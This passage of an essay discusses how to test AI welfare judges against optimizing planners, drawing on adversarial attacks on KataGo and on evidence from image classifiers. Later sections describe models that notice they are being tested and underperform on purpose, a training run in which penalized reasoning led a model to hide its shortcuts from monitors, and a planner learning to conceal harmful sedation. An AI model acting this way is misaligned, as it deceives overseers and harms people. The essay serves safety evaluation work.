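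Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. Training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers then prohibited early passing, which left KataGo about as strong as before, and repeated the attack. This time the attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This attack, mentioned earlier, won about 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move, the attacker won 72% of the time. Yet the attackers played so badly that amateurs could beat them.

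KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, a version from May 2023 beat the original ring attacker in 94.1% of games without searching ahead. A retrained attacker still won 47% of games against a version from the same month, even with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. Anyone who had tested only against the original attacker would have thought the problem nearly solved.

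Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences with freshly trained attackers.

| Defence | New attacker | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions | Earlier attacker, retrained with 8% of the defender's compute | 92% |
| Extra training on ring positions | New attack that induces KataGo to give away two stones, trained with 6% | 91% |
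| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Final attacker from those rounds, trained with 26% | 90% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Separately trained attacker, with under 5% | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | Original attacker, retrained | 78% |

After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, usually more than 95% of the time, but it still lost to new ones. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. In *Beyond the Board*, an online discussion of the results, KataGo's developer confirmed that these included two attacks that had looked different to another participant. The program had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea, which people can explain to a novice.

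The defences did make attacks harder. For example, the separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move instead of 512. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program completely. Over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. No later work appears to have produced a Go program that withstands new attackers.

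### How far Go resembles welfare judgment

KataGo works like a planner with its own welfare judge: it estimates how good a position is and searches for moves that lead to high estimates. An attacker wins by steering the game towards positions that KataGo overrates. Go should be easier to defend than welfare judgment in several ways, because each turn allows only a limited set of moves and the rules determine who won. A planner can write almost anything about a care home, and a panel may disagree about whether the result is good.

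On the other hand, the Go attackers trained for a long time only to beat one frozen program. A planner that writes 1,000 drafts and submits the best puts far less pressure on the judge. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that KataGo never learned to handle rings because it learned mainly by playing against itself. A language model has read many people's objections to drugging, deception and confinement, so it may have fewer gaps of that kind. The Go results show that a program can be very skilled on ordinary cases and still make simple, exploitable mistakes, but the win rates don't predict how often a welfare judge would fail.

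Results from image classifiers are more encouraging. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes work by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, who trained classifiers to resist small changes to pictures and then looked for larger changes that would still fool them. These larger changes also altered what people reported seeing when shown the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The classifiers' remaining errors had become more like human ones, which the essay takes as a clue that better training might eventually remove the strange errors.

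A commenter on the essay doubted that the method would work for human values. Image researchers can assume that slightly altering a picture's pixels doesn't change what it shows, so they can reuse the original label. But in a care-home plan, changing "with consent" to "without consent" is a small edit that greatly changes the residents' lives. People therefore have to judge each new plan separately, which is slow, and their judgments may have exploitable errors too. If a robust welfare judge failed only where people fail, a hurried panel would miss those failures.

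### From weak evidence to strong

The table ranks possible test results from weakest to strongest.

| Result | What it supports | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The judge agrees with people on typical cases | Sound judgment of ordinary lives | Rare mistakes, and mistakes about unusual futures |
| No serious mistake in a large random sample of a planner's drafts | An upper limit on the rate of mistakes for that planner | A search large enough to find rarer ones |
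| Known attacks no longer work | Protection against those attacks | Variations on them, as in Go |
| The panel's verdict on the winners keeps rising with search pressure | More search still helps, up to the largest search tried | A peak just beyond that point, or a few disasters hidden by the average |
| The same holds for adaptive, held-out searches that found planted flaws | Serious flaws are hard to find within the stated budget | A larger budget or a new method |
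| A bound covers every search of a given strength | Freedom to use any search within the limit | Flaws the panel cannot recognize, or a changed planner |

Panel ratings that rise as the search grows are better evidence of robustness than high ratings. Suppose two judges are tested with up to 10,000 candidates per search, and the panel gives the final winners an average of 4 out of 10 in both cases. The average has risen steadily from 2 with the first judge and fallen from 5 with the second. The second judge has already passed its peak, so more search would probably produce worse winners.

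Random testing can supply a limited version of the strongest result. If the city tests 30,000 random drafts from a planner and finds none badly overrated, it can be 95% confident that p, the share of the planner's drafts that are badly overrated, is below one in 10,000. As explained earlier, choosing the best of 100 drafts or a random one from the top 1% makes no draft more than 100 times as likely as before. If p is below one in 10,000, either search therefore picks a badly overrated draft at most 1% of the time. The same limit applies to any other search that makes no draft more than 100 times as likely, even if its designer knows all the judge's weaknesses.

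The guarantee no longer applies once the planner revises drafts in response to scores or trains on those scores, because it can then write plans that it would almost never have written before. The guarantee also depends on the panel recognizing bad plans. If the panel misses half of them, the limit on p doubles, and if it always misses one type of flaw, clean drafts put no limit on how common that flaw is, however many there are.

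### How bad would a failure be?

To tell disappointing plans from disastrous ones, testers could use the scale that Marklund and colleagues proposed in November 2026. As described earlier, it runs from the value of not deploying the agent (the baseline value, B) down to the value of events unrelated to what people want (the orthogonal value, O). Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

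V ≤ (1 − η)B + ηO

For example, suppose a care home would average 60 points of welfare over the coming years without the planner, and an arrangement unrelated to anyone's wishes would be worth 0. If the planner's choices average 45, they undo a quarter of the benefit and are catastrophic to degree 0.25. If they average 15, the degree is 0.75. A robot that knocks over a vase would also leave people below the baseline, but only slightly.

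The baseline includes the improvements that people would have made without the agent. In the paper's small grid world, the baseline value of 7.8 is made up of 4.1 from the state people had already reached and 3.7 from their expected further progress. A welfare test should likewise compare a plan with how the care home would probably develop without it. Otherwise, a planner could get credit for repairs that were already due next spring.

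This helps testers decide in advance what counts as failure. For example, they might require the winners to stay above the baseline at every level of search. It is less helpful for detecting rare disasters, because V is an average over everything the agent might do. If 99% of plans are worth 70 and 1% are worth 0, the average is 69.3, well above a baseline of 60. Testers should therefore apply the scale to individual plans as well.

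The orthogonal value is also hard to estimate outside a toy world. Formally, it comes from the simplest random process that is independent of human preferences, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. In the earlier Minecraft example, that could be an empty world as well as a random one. Nobody knows what value the equivalent for a care home would have. The scale also stops at η = 1, so it cannot distinguish a home reduced to rubble from one designed to torture its residents. The scale helps describe a test's results, but it doesn't make the test better at finding flaws.

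### Judges that notice they are being tested

All the results in the ranking assume that the judge treats test cases like real ones. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that a model may learn to follow safety rules only in situations that resemble alignment training. It could then explain the rules well when asked but ignore them during a task. Developers already look for related problems. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

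A welfare judge might be stricter about consent when a plan looks like an ethics exam. The comparison with routine documents, described among the test designs, can reveal this. If the judge approves 1% of harmful plans when they look like a test and 6% when they look routine, the city should use the 6% figure. A judge's statement that it has noticed a test is also useful evidence, but a judge may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

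The planner may also notice the test and deliberately search less effectively, which would make the judge look more robust than it is. Planting a known flaw helps detect general underperformance, but a planner that recognizes the planted flaw could exploit it and still avoid the others. Testers can reduce this risk by using several planners from different developers and simple random sampling for part of the search.

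### Judges trained on the test

When a judge fails, its developers will want to train it on the failures. This can improve the judge, but it also makes the old test easier to pass, as happened with KataGo. Google's report describes training that made a problem less visible without removing it. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results.

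During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common, but features of the model's solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features track the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end. Because of the drop in shortcut-related words, anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although a single small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

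A welfare judge whose developers reward it for discussing consent might learn to include a paragraph about consent in every verdict and still give a 9.5 to a care home that sedates its residents. A planner that loses points for mentioning sedatives might learn to leave them out of its description, which would make the plan harder to check without helping the residents.

Developers can still train on the failures they find, but they need new tests afterward. They could keep whole types of flaw out of training, such as every harm involving housing, and have people who did not work on the judge write the new cases. If the judge improves only on the flaws it trained on, it has probably learned to recognize the test. The final test should also measure which scenarios the judge approves, as well as the reasons it gives.

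### Stronger planners

Testers can only use the planners they have, but a city may later connect its judge to a better one. Even if a judge holds up against 10,000 drafts from today's planner, a stronger planner may write overrated plans far more often, and the limit on their rate estimated from the earlier test would no longer apply.

Baum explains how more training could have this effect. Suppose a planner gains 3 points by secretly sedating residents, because this frees money for other things, and loses 10 points if a monitor detects it. With a 40% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 4 points, so sedation lowers the planner's expected reward. If training teaches the planner to hide the sedatives better and the chance of detection falls to 20%, the expected penalty is 2 points, and reward optimization now favours sedation. A better monitor would raise the chance of detection again,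 but further training might lower it.

The Go results also show the danger of extrapolating from a weak attacker. The separately trained attacker, which used under 5% of the defender's compute, won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, and further training had stopped helping. The final attacker from the nine rounds, which used 26% of the defender's compute, won 42% of games even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. A tester who had seen only the first result might have wrongly concluded that deeper search solved the problem.

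Testers can check their forecasts on a series of increasingly strong planners. They would use results from the weaker planners to predict how often the judge fails against the strongest, then run that test. An accurate prediction gives some reason to trust a forecast for a slightly stronger planner, but much less reason to trust a forecast for a planner that can do something new, such as work out from a few verdicts how the judge assigns scores. Approval of a judge should therefore specify which planner it covers and expire when that planner changes.

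### What a failed test shows

A single confirmed failure proves that a judge has a flaw the search can reach, so it disproves any claim that the judge is safe against searches of that kind, however many ordinary cases it gets right. The failure has to be confirmed because the error may lie in the reference verdict or in whatever flagged the plan. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects reported attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged cases that people confirm. If an automated check flags failures in 20% of searches and people confirm half of them, the corrected rate is 10%.

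One failure doesn't show how common the flaw is. The search may have needed a million attempts to find it, and the model may still judge well enough to choose among four drafts. The failure also doesn't show that the model lacks a sound idea of welfare, since the model may have missed a sentence in a long plan or responded to a stray phrase. If the highest-scoring text was gibberish, the result is weak evidence about how the model judges readable plans. And a model that overrates a care home that sedates its residents would not necessarily sedate anyone if it ran the home.

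The most useful thing to learn from a failure is how far it extends. Testers can change the drug, the setting and the wording, and record which versions still get a high score. If the high score depends on one odd phrase, removing that phrase may be enough. If the judge gives high scores whenever residents seem content, regardless of what keeps them content, the fault is in how it scores contentment. The city should then not let a planner search for the judge's highest scores until retraining has fixed the fault and new searches have failed to reproduce it.
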